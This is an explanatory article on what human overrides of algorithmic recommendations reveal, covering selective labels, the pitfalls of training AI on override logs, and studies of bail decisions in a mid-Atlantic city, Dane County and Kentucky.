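# What human overrides of algorithmic recommendations reveal, and when to learn from them

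## What an override is and what it can tell us

Courts, hospitals, banks and welfare agencies use algorithms to advise staff who make the final decision. The algorithm takes the recorded facts of a case, often turns them into an estimate of risk, and recommends an action. A decision that follows the recommendation is an acceptance, even if the person gave it no thought, and any other decision is an override. Some developers of AI systems now want to train them on logs of these decisions, since an override looks like an expert correcting a machine. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make that case for medicine in *Learning from Disagreement*, where they regard a doctor's override as one of the richest signals available. How far an override is a correction depends on the person's reason for it, which the log rarely includes.

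Suppose a public library's software uses borrowing records to predict whether a borrower will be late again, and recommends that staff charge the late fee if so and waive it if not. A librarian who charges a fee the software recommends waiving makes a harsh override, one stricter than the recommendation, and a librarian who waives a fee it recommends charging makes a lenient override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses the same terms for bail judges, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A lenient override releases a defendant the algorithm recommends detaining, and a harsh override detains one it recommends releasing.

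### Why people override

Suppose the library's log for one afternoon contains the line "recommended: charge; done: waived".

Perhaps the borrower told the librarian about a month in hospital, which does not appear in the borrowing record and makes another late return unlikely. Facts that the person can see and the algorithm cannot are called private information. Only some private information helps predict the outcome. As Angelova and colleagues point out, a judge may know of a real danger that the algorithm leaves out, but the judge also sees the defendant's face and knows whether the local football team won that week.

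Perhaps the librarian agreed with the software about the borrower but had a different goal. The library bought the software to get books back on time, while the librarian cares more that families keep coming. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a similar gap at a child-abuse hotline, where a risk score covers only part of what the worker has to weigh. The worker must also consider the agency's resources, recent investigations and what the caller said, and so can trust the score completely and still decide against it.

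Two people can also share a goal and differ only in how much risk they will put up with. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give a simple formula for this. Let N be the cost of a needless detention and B the cost of a bad release, one after which the defendant commits a crime or misses court. If the probability of trouble is p, releasing costs p × B on average and detaining costs (1 − p) × N. The judge does best to release as long as p is no higher than

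threshold = N / (N + B).

A judge who thinks a bad release is four times as bad as a needless detention has a detention threshold of 20% risk, while one who thinks they are equally bad has a threshold of 50%. If a defendant has a 30% risk, the first judge will detain and the second will release, even if they agree on all the facts. If the algorithm's designers chose 20%, the second judge will override it repeatedly, and those overrides will give no new information about the defendants.

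Decision-makers may also weigh the consequences for themselves. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) gives the example of officials who put too much weight on mistakes that damage their reputation, such as releasing a defendant who reoffends, and too little on needless detention, which few people notice.

An override can also come from error, as when the librarian misreads the due date, or from prejudice, as when the librarian waives fees for people who seem like neighbours and charges everyone else. Practical obstacles can also lead to overrides. The librarian might waive a fee because the queue has reached the door and taking a payment takes three minutes, while waiving it takes one click. Workload can change how people treat a whole class of recommendations. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, a 2025 paper, models decision-makers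 who respond less once they reach the limit of their capacity, and it discusses alert fatigue, the dulling of attention that follows many false alarms.

All of these look the same in the log. Singh and colleagues sort doctors' overrides into five types by cause, but they have to infer the type from patterns. Asking people to record their reason would help somewhat, but few would admit to prejudice, and people who have made a mistake usually don't know it.

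### Why an acceptance is ambiguous too

A person can accept a recommendation without agreeing with it. One cause is automation bias, which means following a recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe the bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It can lead to a commission error, in which the person acts on bad advice, as when the librarian charges a fee although the slip in the borrower's hand shows that the book came back on time. It can also lead to an omission error, in which the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Under the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, human oversight includes awareness of this tendency and the power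 to "disregard, override or reverse" a high-risk system's output.

Singh and colleagues imagine a clinician early in her career who accepts 95% of all recommendations. Her acceptance of any particular one gives almost no information about its quality, since she might accept a bad recommendation about as readily as a good one.

People may also accept a recommendation against their own judgement because overriding it can mean filling in a form, persuading a supervisor, or taking the blame if the case goes badly. McLaughlin and Spiess add this to their formula as a penalty, P, which the judge incurs after releasing someone against advice who then causes trouble. When the algorithm recommends detention, the threshold for release becomes N / (N + B + P). If N is 1 and B is 4, as before, a penalty of 5 lowers the threshold from 20% to 10%. Suppose the judge hears something reassuring in court and,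 after taking the recommendation into account, puts a defendant's risk at 15%. The judge would release the defendant if there were no penalty, but detains them because of it, so the log shows an acceptance and no record of the reassuring fact.

Algorithm aversion, by contrast, means disregarding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) illustrates this with a drive to work. A driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late will shrug off the mistake. If a satellite navigation device had made the same mistake, many drivers would be reluctant to use it again in a similar situation. Such overrides are reactions to an earlier error and may have little to do with the current case.

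De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have studied automation bias and algorithm aversion in different kinds of tasks. Research on automation bias is largely about diagnosis in cockpits and clinics, where there is a right answer to find, while research on aversion is mostly about forecasts of what people will do. Every forecaster gets many of those wrong, so people who use a forecasting algorithm will often see it fail, however good it is.

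### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail decisions can be judged by their outcomes, rather than by the motives behind them, in only some cases. The court finds out whether a released defendant comes back without a new arrest, but it cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. "Labels" are the known outcomes from which a model learns, and here they exist only for defendants who were released.

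| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | Type of decision | What the court learns about the defendant's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Acceptance | Whether the defendant returned and stayed out of trouble |
| Release | Detain | Harsh override | Nothing |
| Detain | Release | Lenient override | Whether the defendant returned and stayed out of trouble |
| Detain | Detain | Acceptance | Nothing |

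Anyone with the court's files can check a lenient override against what the defendant did after release, but a harsh override can't be checked this way because the defendant was detained. If a judge detains 100 people against the algorithm's advice, the files would look the same whether none or all of them would have caused trouble if released.

Lending has the same gap. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working on small loans. When the loan officer made a loan that the algorithm would have refused, repayment data showed who was right. When the officer refused a loan that the algorithm would have made, there was no repayment data. Without further assumptions, the uncertainty about how the algorithm compares with the officers grows in proportion to the share of all applicants in this second group. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*,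 notes that the gap may also push people towards harsh decisions, because only lenient ones can turn into visible mistakes.

Outcomes from similar people are not enough to fill in the missing outcomes. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and the judge releases the 80 whose relatives came to court and detains the 20 who came alone. Of the 80 released, 8 get into trouble, a rate of 10%. Applying that rate to the other 20 assumes that the relatives' presence had no bearing on risk, even though the judge thought it mattered a great deal. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, a 2026 paper on comparing algorithms with human decision-makers, notes that the problem is compounded because the judge may act on information missing from the recorded data.

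A model trained only on released defendants therefore estimates who gets into trouble among people a judge already chose to release, not who would get into trouble if released, as its users suppose. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this problem in general terms. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) adds that the missing outcomes make a model harder to test as well as to build. Statisticians can partly work around this, and several of their methods use the random assignment of cases to different judges or different advice.

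### Counting overrides and learning from them

The override rate is the share of recommendations that people override. It is easy to compute, but it doesn't show why people accept or override recommendations, or whether they are right to. Two librarians may each override 20 of 100 recommendations, even if one is right every time and the other is wrong every time. A low rate may reflect good advice, automation bias or fear of blame. The quality of overrides depends on whether the decisions turned out better, by some stated goal, than the recommendations would have.

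Override records can be used to train a system or to test it, and the two uses differ in the quality of data they need. Training adjusts the system so that its future recommendations move towards what people did. Testing leaves the system unchanged and scores its recommendations against the record. Training needs many cases and can work despite some random error in them, but not if the errors lean one way. A test can use far fewer cases, but there must be reason to believe that the recorded decisions were correct.

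Naive learning ignores these differences by training on every override as if the person were right and on every acceptance as if the person agreed. Suppose the library has 100 overrides in which the software recommended charging and the librarian waived, and an all-knowing observer can sort them by reason.

| Reason | Overrides | What they support |
|---|---|---|
| Correct private information | 40 | Waiving was right for these borrowers, because of facts missing from the record |
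| A different goal | 20 | The librarians wanted something the library had not asked for |
| A mistake | 25 | Nothing in favour of waiving |
| Lack of time | 15 | The desk was short of staff |

A developer who trains naively turns each override into a preference pair, which records that one action was preferred to another in a given situation. All 100 pairs rank waiving above charging. The developer then uses the pairs to fit a reward model, which scores how good an action is, and the scores for waiving go up for every borrower with a similar record. Only 40 of the 100 pairs are correct by the library's own goal, or 60 if the library decides that its librarians had the better goal. More data of the same kind would not help, since 10,000 overrides in the same proportions would give the same result with more confidence.

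Even the 40 sound overrides can mislead. The software has no data on the hospital stay, so it will start to waive fees for borrowers with the same record who were healthy. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses the term "imitation gap" for this mismatch between an expert who sees the whole situation and a learner who sees part of it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a driving example, in which a learner with only visual data copies a driver who can also hear car horns.

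*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives the simple example of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student starts in the middle and can see only a short distance. Over many demonstrations, the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, so the student learns to choose left or right at random at each step and wanders until an end comes into view. The student would do better to pick one end, walk to it, and turn back if the goal is not there, but the teacher never demonstrates this kind of search because it never needs to search. In the library, the equivalent of searching would be to ask the borrower why the book was late.

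Testing on the raw record causes an error that is harder to notice. Suppose the library scores new versions of its software by how often they match the librarians on those same 100 cases. A version that copies every waiver scores 100. A version that had all the missing facts and decided every case correctly by the library's goal would waive 40 fees and charge the other 60, scoring 40. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, raise the same objection to software that reads X-rays. Developers usually train it to predict radiologists' judgments, which reflect tiredness and bias as well as expertise. They then check its predictions against more of those judgments, so a copied error counts as a correct answer.

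The same 100 cases could still make a decent test if someone established the reason for each override. In the 40 based on private information, a good system should change its recommendation once it has the missing fact. In the 40 caused by mistakes and lack of time, it should repeat its original recommendation. The remaining 20 have no correct answer until the library decides what its late fees are for.

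## Bail judges and accuracy: a large US city and Dane County, Wisconsin

No one can reliably sort real bail judges' overrides by reason, but researchers can still test whether a judge's overrides, taken together, led to fewer bad outcomes than the recommendations would have. Angelova and colleagues did this for a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States and found that most judges did worse than the algorithm. In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, however, the recommendations did not improve the judge's decisions, and following them blindly would have put bail on more people who did not need it. The results conflict partly because the two teams measured different things.

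### The city and its judges

The city began giving its bail judges risk scores in the mid-2000s. For each defendant, the judge gets a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Defendants who score 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases, get a recommendation to detain. The rest get a recommendation to release, most of them with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

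The report also lists facts that the algorithm does not use, including the defendant's address, race and the details of the charge. A pretrial services officer can add a warning, such as that the defendant is a threat to a witness. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which is held by video, usually lasts less than five minutes and almost never involves a prosecutor. Angelova and colleagues could therefore read most of what the judges had read, including private information not used in the score.

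Their working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. They still paid attention to the algorithm, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its advice switches from release to detain. By law, these judges have a single aim, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends.

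### Matching the release rate

A judge's misconduct rate is the share of the defendants she released who then got into trouble. Comparing it directly with the algorithm's rate would be misleading, because anyone who releases fewer people can leave out the riskiest. Suppose the algorithm would release 85 of 100 defendants and 11 of them would get into trouble, a rate of 12.9%. A cautious judge releases 70 of the same 100, and 7 get into trouble, a rate of 10%. Her rate is lower, but she may simply fear a bad release more than the algorithm's designers do.

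Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. They rank the defendants by score and move the cutoff until the algorithm would also release 70. If 6 of those 70 would get into trouble, the algorithm's rate is 8.6%, and the judge did worse by 1.4 points. In general,

effect of a judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

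A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking and only wanted to release fewer people would score zero, because she would have released the same 70 people. A positive score means the people a judge released in place of the algorithm's choices were riskier than those choices. The measure therefore excludes overrides that come purely from a different tolerance for risk and captures only the judge's skill at telling who will get into trouble.

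### Filling in the missing outcomes

The judge will have detained some of the algorithm's 70 choices, so the selective labels problem arises again, in a severe form. Without assumptions about the missing outcomes, Angelova and colleagues could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

The court's staffing let the researchers work around this problem. The court sits around the clock and about 60 judges rotate through the shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random. Once the researchers adjust for the shift, every judge faces roughly the same mix of defendants, so the share who would get into trouble if released must also be about the same, although nobody observes that share directly.

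To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose three judges release 80%, 90% and 95% of the defendants below some score cutoff, and the defendants' misconduct rates are 14%, 16% and 17%, respectively. The misconduct rate rises by one percentage point for every five-point increase in the release rate, so a straight line through the three judges' results reaches 18% at full release. An algorithm with this cutoff would release everyone below it, so its estimated misconduct rate is 18%.

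The most lenient judges matter most to this estimate because they leave the fewest outcomes unknown. For the judge who releases 80%, the true rate is 11.2% if none of the people she detained would have got into trouble, and 31.2% if all of them would have. For the judge who releases 95%, the range is only 16.2% to 21.2%. The straight line gives an estimate within that narrower range, but it would be wrong if the last 5% were far more dangerous, or far safer, than the trend suggests.

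In the city's real data, the line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. The researchers repeated the exercise at cutoffs that would release anywhere from just under 70% of defendants to all of them, then connected the results so that they could compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also tried stopping the line at the most lenient judge and assuming the best or the worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% in the main estimate, so the finding does not depend much on the part of the line beyond that judge.

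### What the overrides did to misconduct

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at the release rates they chose. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues reported the same shares in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

Nearly 70% of the judges also did worse than chance. Releasing defendants at random would produce a misconduct rate of about 14.7%, the same as for all defendants, however many were released. Among the defendants the judges actually released, the rate was 15.9%. Taken at face value, this means the people in jail were on average less likely to commit misconduct than the people the judges released. The city could have released everyone and had a lower rate of misconduct, though more incidents.

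The comparison with chance is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The 14.7% figure has a standard error of 1.0 point, nearly as large as the gap between it and the figure for chance. The estimate that 69% of judges did worse than chance has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 97%. The estimate that 90% did worse than the algorithm has a standard error of 6 points.

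The city's algorithm was only slightly better than a lottery. At its own cutoff, it would have released about 84% of defendants, with a misconduct rate of 13.8%, less than one percentage point better than drawing lots. The judges did 2.4 points worse than the algorithm, and about half of that gap would remain if they were compared with a lottery instead. The researchers also used the same facts to build a more complex machine-learning model, which improved on the city's algorithm by 0.4 points, and 95% of the judges did worse than this model.

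The researchers estimate that automating the decisions at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 incidents of misconduct a year. A developer who trained a new algorithm on all these overrides as if they were corrections would mostly be copying judges who were worse at the task than the original algorithm.

### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues can estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm but can't reliably identify which ones. The average judge in the data handled about 610 cases and released about 500 defendants. By a rough calculation, luck alone would commonly move such a judge's misconduct rate by 1.6 points in either direction, and that of a judge with only 100 cases by about 4 points. Differences between judges do partly persist. Among 54 judges with enough cases to split in two, a judge whose first half predicted one extra point of misconduct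 relative to the algorithm had on average 0.7 extra points in the second half. But several hundred cases each were too few to measure most of these judges' skill, which makes it hard to weight overrides by the skill of the person making them.

To find out what good judges did differently, the researchers split the 62 into two groups. The low-skill group contains the judges with at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, and the high-skill group contains the rest. The high-skill group can therefore include judges who are probably somewhat worse than the algorithm. At the same release rates, the high-skill group had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm, and the low-skill group had 3.5 points more. Some of that gap may be luck, because the researchers used the same outcomes to sort the judges.

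The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar points on the risk scale and for defendants with similar records. Both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than other defendants with the same score. Experience, gender, race, political party and a past as a prosecutor did not predict skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, though with a standard error of 12 points. A developer could not tell whose overrides to trust just by looking at how often judges overrode the algorithm and for what kind of defendant.

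The difference seems to lie in how the judges used facts outside the score. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the facts that the algorithm also uses, then estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the judges had always decided as predicted. The two groups' predicted decisions performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. High-skill judges tended to know something useful when they departed from the predictions, so their actual decisions turned out better than the predicted ones, while low-skill judges' departures mostly added error and made their results worse.

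The pretrial reports give some idea of where low-skill judges went wrong. Compared with high-skill judges, they were more reluctant to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a good predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult and people about whom the pretrial officer had added a warning, both of which predict misconduct. They also set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often, and did particularly badly in those cases. To use cash bail well, a judge has to know what the defendant can afford, which is not in the report. High-skill judges more often attached conditions such as supervision or requirements about drugs and alcohol.

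Low-skill judges also reacted more to shocking cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. The researchers looked at what happened after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another grave violent crime while on pretrial release. Although a different judge had usually released that person, release rates for other defendants fell by 5.4 points over the next four shifts, returning to normal by the end of them. The fall came from low-skill judges, while high-skill judges showed no detectable change.

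Most of the extra detentions after such a case were harsh overrides of defendants with low scores. The release rate for non-white defendants fell by 10 points, while the rate for white defendants barely changed. Misconduct among the defendants judges still released did not measurably fall, though that estimate is rough. It should have fallen if the judges had been picking out dangerous people.

In a survey, 28 of the judges rated 19 factors by their importance in setting cash bail. Both groups gave similar weight to facts that the algorithm uses, but high-skill judges gave less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances. These differences are only about twice their standard errors, but the answers are consistent with the court records.

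### Whether the judges had another goal

So far, a judge's skill has meant skill at preventing misconduct by defendants. If the judges also had other aims, some decisions that look like bad predictions could reflect those aims instead, as with the librarian who wanted families to keep coming. The law forbids bail judges in this city to pursue other aims, but they may still do so.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges' priorities could explain the results. For example, low-skill judges might have cared mainly about serious crime and been willing to risk a few missed court dates. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

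Judges who did well on accuracy also tended to do well on fairness, so the low-skill judges were not, in general, accepting more misconduct in return for treating racial groups more equally. About a third of judges did produce smaller gaps than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, though discretion can also widen such gaps, as the economist Albright found in Kentucky. The researchers also checked whether judges were favouring a particular group of defendants, defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

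These checks make a hidden goal an unlikely explanation for the whole result, but they can't rule it out. A judge might knowingly take a slightly higher risk to let a single parent go home, and a breakdown by race, age, education and charge would not reveal it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) also provides direct evidence that bail judges respond to more than risk. Just before a vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Anyone reading a log of those few weeks would have seen more acceptances, even though the advice had not improved.

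### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, researchers from Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab randomized the recommendations. The county was trying out the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk tool developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. The PSA uses a person's age, criminal history and current charge to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and to flag a raised risk of violence. A second formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend either a "signature bond", which means release without paying anything, or cash bail, which requires a deposit before release.

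In a trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in only a randomly chosen half of first hearings. The researchers could compute the recommendation for every hearing. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
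|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge more lenient than the PSA | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the PSA | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The override rate is 24.5%, counting only the disagreements in the right-hand column, because a judge cannot override advice they have not seen. The advice had little to do with most of the acceptances. As the left-hand column shows, the judge matched the PSA in 70% of cases without seeing it, and showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 points. An ordinary log could not have shown this because it includes only cases in which the person saw the advice.

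The judge overrode 11% of the recommendations for a signature bond and 48% of those for cash bail. The rates were similar in the mid-Atlantic city, where judges overrode 12% of recommendations for release and 54% of those for detention, but researchers studying that city reached the opposite conclusion about whether the judges or the algorithm was right.

#### The judge with and without the PSA

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A bad release is a signature bond for someone who then gets into trouble. A needless bail is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Because of selective labels, the court's records show only the bad releases.

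Random assignment lets researchers compare needless bails without counting them. The two halves of the trial contain, on average, the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose that, in each 100 cases, the judge gives signature bonds to 60 such people when the PSA is hidden and to 58 when it is visible. The total number of such people is unknown, but if it is the same in both halves, the judge must have imposed two more needless bails with the PSA than without it.

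By this method, showing the judge the recommendations made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error or to the total. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at cases in which the PSA recommended cash bail, and found no clear evidence that the judge released more of the right people when knowingly overriding the recommendation.

They then worked out rules for when to show a judge the PSA's recommendation. The best rule they found would show it only in extreme cases, where the person had high scores and a flag for violence. This rule would reduce errors by about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

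#### The PSA alone

No one in the trial got a decision from the PSA alone, so the researchers had to work out what such decisions would have led to. When the judge gave a signature bond, the outcome is on record, even if the PSA recommended bail. When the judge gave bail and the PSA recommended it, the outcome is missing, but it counts equally for both and cancels out of the comparison. In the remaining 7% to 9% of cases, the judge gave bail although the PSA recommended a signature bond. The researchers considered every possible outcome for this group, which gave a range for the difference between judge and PSA rather than a single number.

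Even with that uncertainty, the PSA alone would have produced clearly more needless bails than the judge, whether or not the judge had seen the recommendation. The number of bad releases did not differ significantly in most comparisons. The researchers ran the same test on Llama 3, an open language model now several generations old, giving it the facts that go into the PSA. It was also harsher than the judge and would have imposed more needless bails.

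Whether this makes the judge better overall depends on how bad each error is. In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the judge is clearly preferable to the PSA for anyone who thinks a needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. For anyone with a lower ratio, including those who think the bad release is the worse error, the results on new crime don't clearly show whether the judge or the PSA did better.

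The 2024 version has a firmer result for violent crime, which only 5% of arrestees went on to commit. On this outcome, the judge was preferable to the PSA alone even if a bad release is considered nearly three times as bad as a needless bail. The PSA alone was not clearly better than the judge at any ratio the researchers tried.

These results use about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues call them an illustration of their method. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarize the final report, which covers the whole trial, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The PSA shifted decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was visible, against 58% when it was hidden. But 28% of people whose PSA was visible and 27% of those whose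 PSA was hidden went on to commit a new crime, a difference that chance can explain. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

### Why the two studies disagree

One reason is that the PSA was much stricter than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%, whether or not the judge saw the PSA. Using the PSA alone would therefore have meant bail for many more people, and for different people. Only a quarter of arrestees went on to commit a new crime, so many of the extra bails would probably have been unnecessary. Angelova and colleagues removed this kind of difference by matching release rates. To test whether the PSA is also worse than the judge at ranking people by risk, one would have to raise its cutoff until it recommended bail for 25% of them.

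The PSA also seems to have been a weak predictor in Dane County. Griffin and colleagues report that people with high scores for missing court did so only modestly more often than people with low scores. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its tool on its own defendants and updated it several times, yet the tool beat a lottery by less than a point. The judges there did worse than the lottery.

The judges also worked in different conditions. In the city, they usually decided from a written report before anyone had spoken. PBS Wisconsin described a Dane County hearing in which a representative of the district attorney asked for $300 bail for a man with three pending cases and a missed court date, and a public defender asked for a signature bond. The presiding official, called a commissioner, said it was a close call and followed the PSA. People who hear both sides argue may pick up more useful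 private information than people who read a report, though neither study tested this.

Skill may also differ between courts. In the city, the misconduct rate for a judge near the top of the range was 6.6 points higher than for one near the bottom. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse Dane County's decisions as those of a single human judge. A court with only a few decision-makers could easily be better or worse than the city's average.

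The two studies also looked at different decisions. Angelova and colleagues compared people who left jail with people who stayed there, and someone in jail can hardly miss court or commit a crime in the city. In Dane County, cash bail does not always keep people in jail, because some pay and go home. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would get into trouble on a signature bond but not on bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either decision.

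Ben-Michael and colleagues count bail as correct for anyone who would get into trouble on a signature bond, even if that person would also get into trouble on bail, which they acknowledge is a limitation. They also describe an earlier analysis of the trial by Imai and colleagues, which separated people into three groups: those whose misconduct a stricter decision would prevent, those who would get into trouble regardless, and those who never would. That distinction requires stronger assumptions, but without it an override can count as a mistake even when following the recommendation would not have prevented the misconduct.

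The city study has 20 times as many cases as the Dane County trial, but it depends on a straight line drawn through judges' release rates. The trial doesn't, because the researchers controlled who saw the recommendation. Only the trial included judges who worked without the algorithm's advice. Angelova and colleagues can say that most of the city's judges would have done better to follow the algorithm, but not whether seeing its advice made those judges' decisions better or worse.

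## Kentucky bail and Virginia sentencing: overrides shaped by race, age and blame

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that bail judges release most defendants without requiring money bail. Judges overrode this advice more than half the time, and more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Most of this racial difference arose because judges in counties with mostly white defendants took up the advice more readily than judges elsewhere. The advice also changed decisions without giving judges any new facts, perhaps because a judge who follows official advice can share the blame if a release goes wrong. In Virginia, judges sentenced young offenders more leniently than the state's risk scores implied, and whether this was wrong depends on the purpose of sentencing.

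### Kentucky's reform

A Kentucky judge makes the first bail decision within 24 hours of a booking, in a phone call of a few minutes with a pretrial officer, who is a court employee. The officer calculates a risk score from a checklist of 12 questions, which McKay reproduces. A pending case adds 7 points. A past failure to appear in court, a previous misdemeanor conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse add 2 points each. A defendant with all four scores 13, which is moderate risk. A previous felony conviction would add one more point and put the same defendant in the high-risk group. The judge hears only whether the risk is low, moderate or high.

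Until June 2011, the officer could leave the risk level out of the call. House Bill 463, a state law meant to reduce the number of people in jail, then required the officer to include it. The law also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of cases, and made no recommendation for the rest. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough (Albright 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

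Before the law, judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail. Recommending release only for scores below 4 would have matched that rate, but the state chose to recommend it for all scores below 14. Many of the overrides that followed were therefore probably disagreements with the legislature about how much risk to accept, like the overrides by the judge with a different threshold in McLaughlin and Spiess's formula.

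*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018), the first study of the reform, used records of more than a million Kentucky cases to follow trends before and after the law. Judges set money bail less often at first, then gradually returned towards their earlier practice. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the early effect had disappeared by 2016. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial increased after the reform.

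The typical judge overrode the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, according to a brief on Kentucky and Virginia by Stevenson and Doleac (2018). The release rate rose by 4 percentage points. It would have risen by 37 points among low- and moderate-risk defendants if judges had always followed the recommendation, according to a summary by the brief's publisher, the American Constitution Society (2018). Some judges released over 70% of these defendants without money bail, while others released almost none.

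### Two routes to a racial gap

Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, examined 383,080 first bail decisions that 563 Kentucky judges made about male defendants between mid-2009 and mid-2013. After the reform, white defendants became more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail, and differences in risk level did not explain the gap. Judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same risk level.

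This can happen even if every judge treats similar people alike. Suppose two counties each have 100 defendants with the same score, all recommended for release without money bail. The judge in County A accepts 50% of the recommendations and the judge in County B accepts 30%, and both ignore race.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Acceptance rate | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
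|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 90 | 10 | 50% | 45 | 5 |
| County B | 50 | 50 | 30% | 15 | 15 |
| Both counties | 140 | 60 | 40% | 60 (43%) | 20 (33%) |

Black defendants do worse overall because more of them live in the stricter judge's county. The disparity can also arise when the same judge accepts the recommendation for a white defendant but overrides it for a Black defendant with a similar record.

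To tell the two routes apart, Albright first adjusted for what the judge could see, such as the charge and the criminal record. This barely changed the gap. Albright then compared defendants who came before the same judge in the same month. For low-risk defendants, this removed most of the increase in the gap, so differences between judges had caused most of it. For moderate-risk defendants, a gap remained that had not existed before the reform, a finding from Albright's paper that Molyneaux (2024) also reports in *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* One possible explanation is that when a label is as crude as "moderate", judges use assumptions about the defendant's race to fill in what it leaves out. Albright calls the evidence for this "suggestive".

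An earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) re-examined the question with cleaner data. It started after March 2011, when the state changed the points on its checklist, and left out offences for which the reform law also required police to stop making arrests. Before the reform, about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants avoided money bail. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but by only 9.4 for Black defendants.

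When Albright's analysis allowed for each judge responding differently to the reform, the racial difference in its effect shrank from 8 points to about 2 and was no longer statistically significant. Stevenson, using a different method, had similarly found no effect on racial disparities after accounting for separate trends in each court. Differences between judges are therefore the better-supported explanation. Unequal treatment by the same judge can't be ruled out, partly because the later study pools low- and moderate-risk defendants and could miss it if it occurred only in the moderate group.

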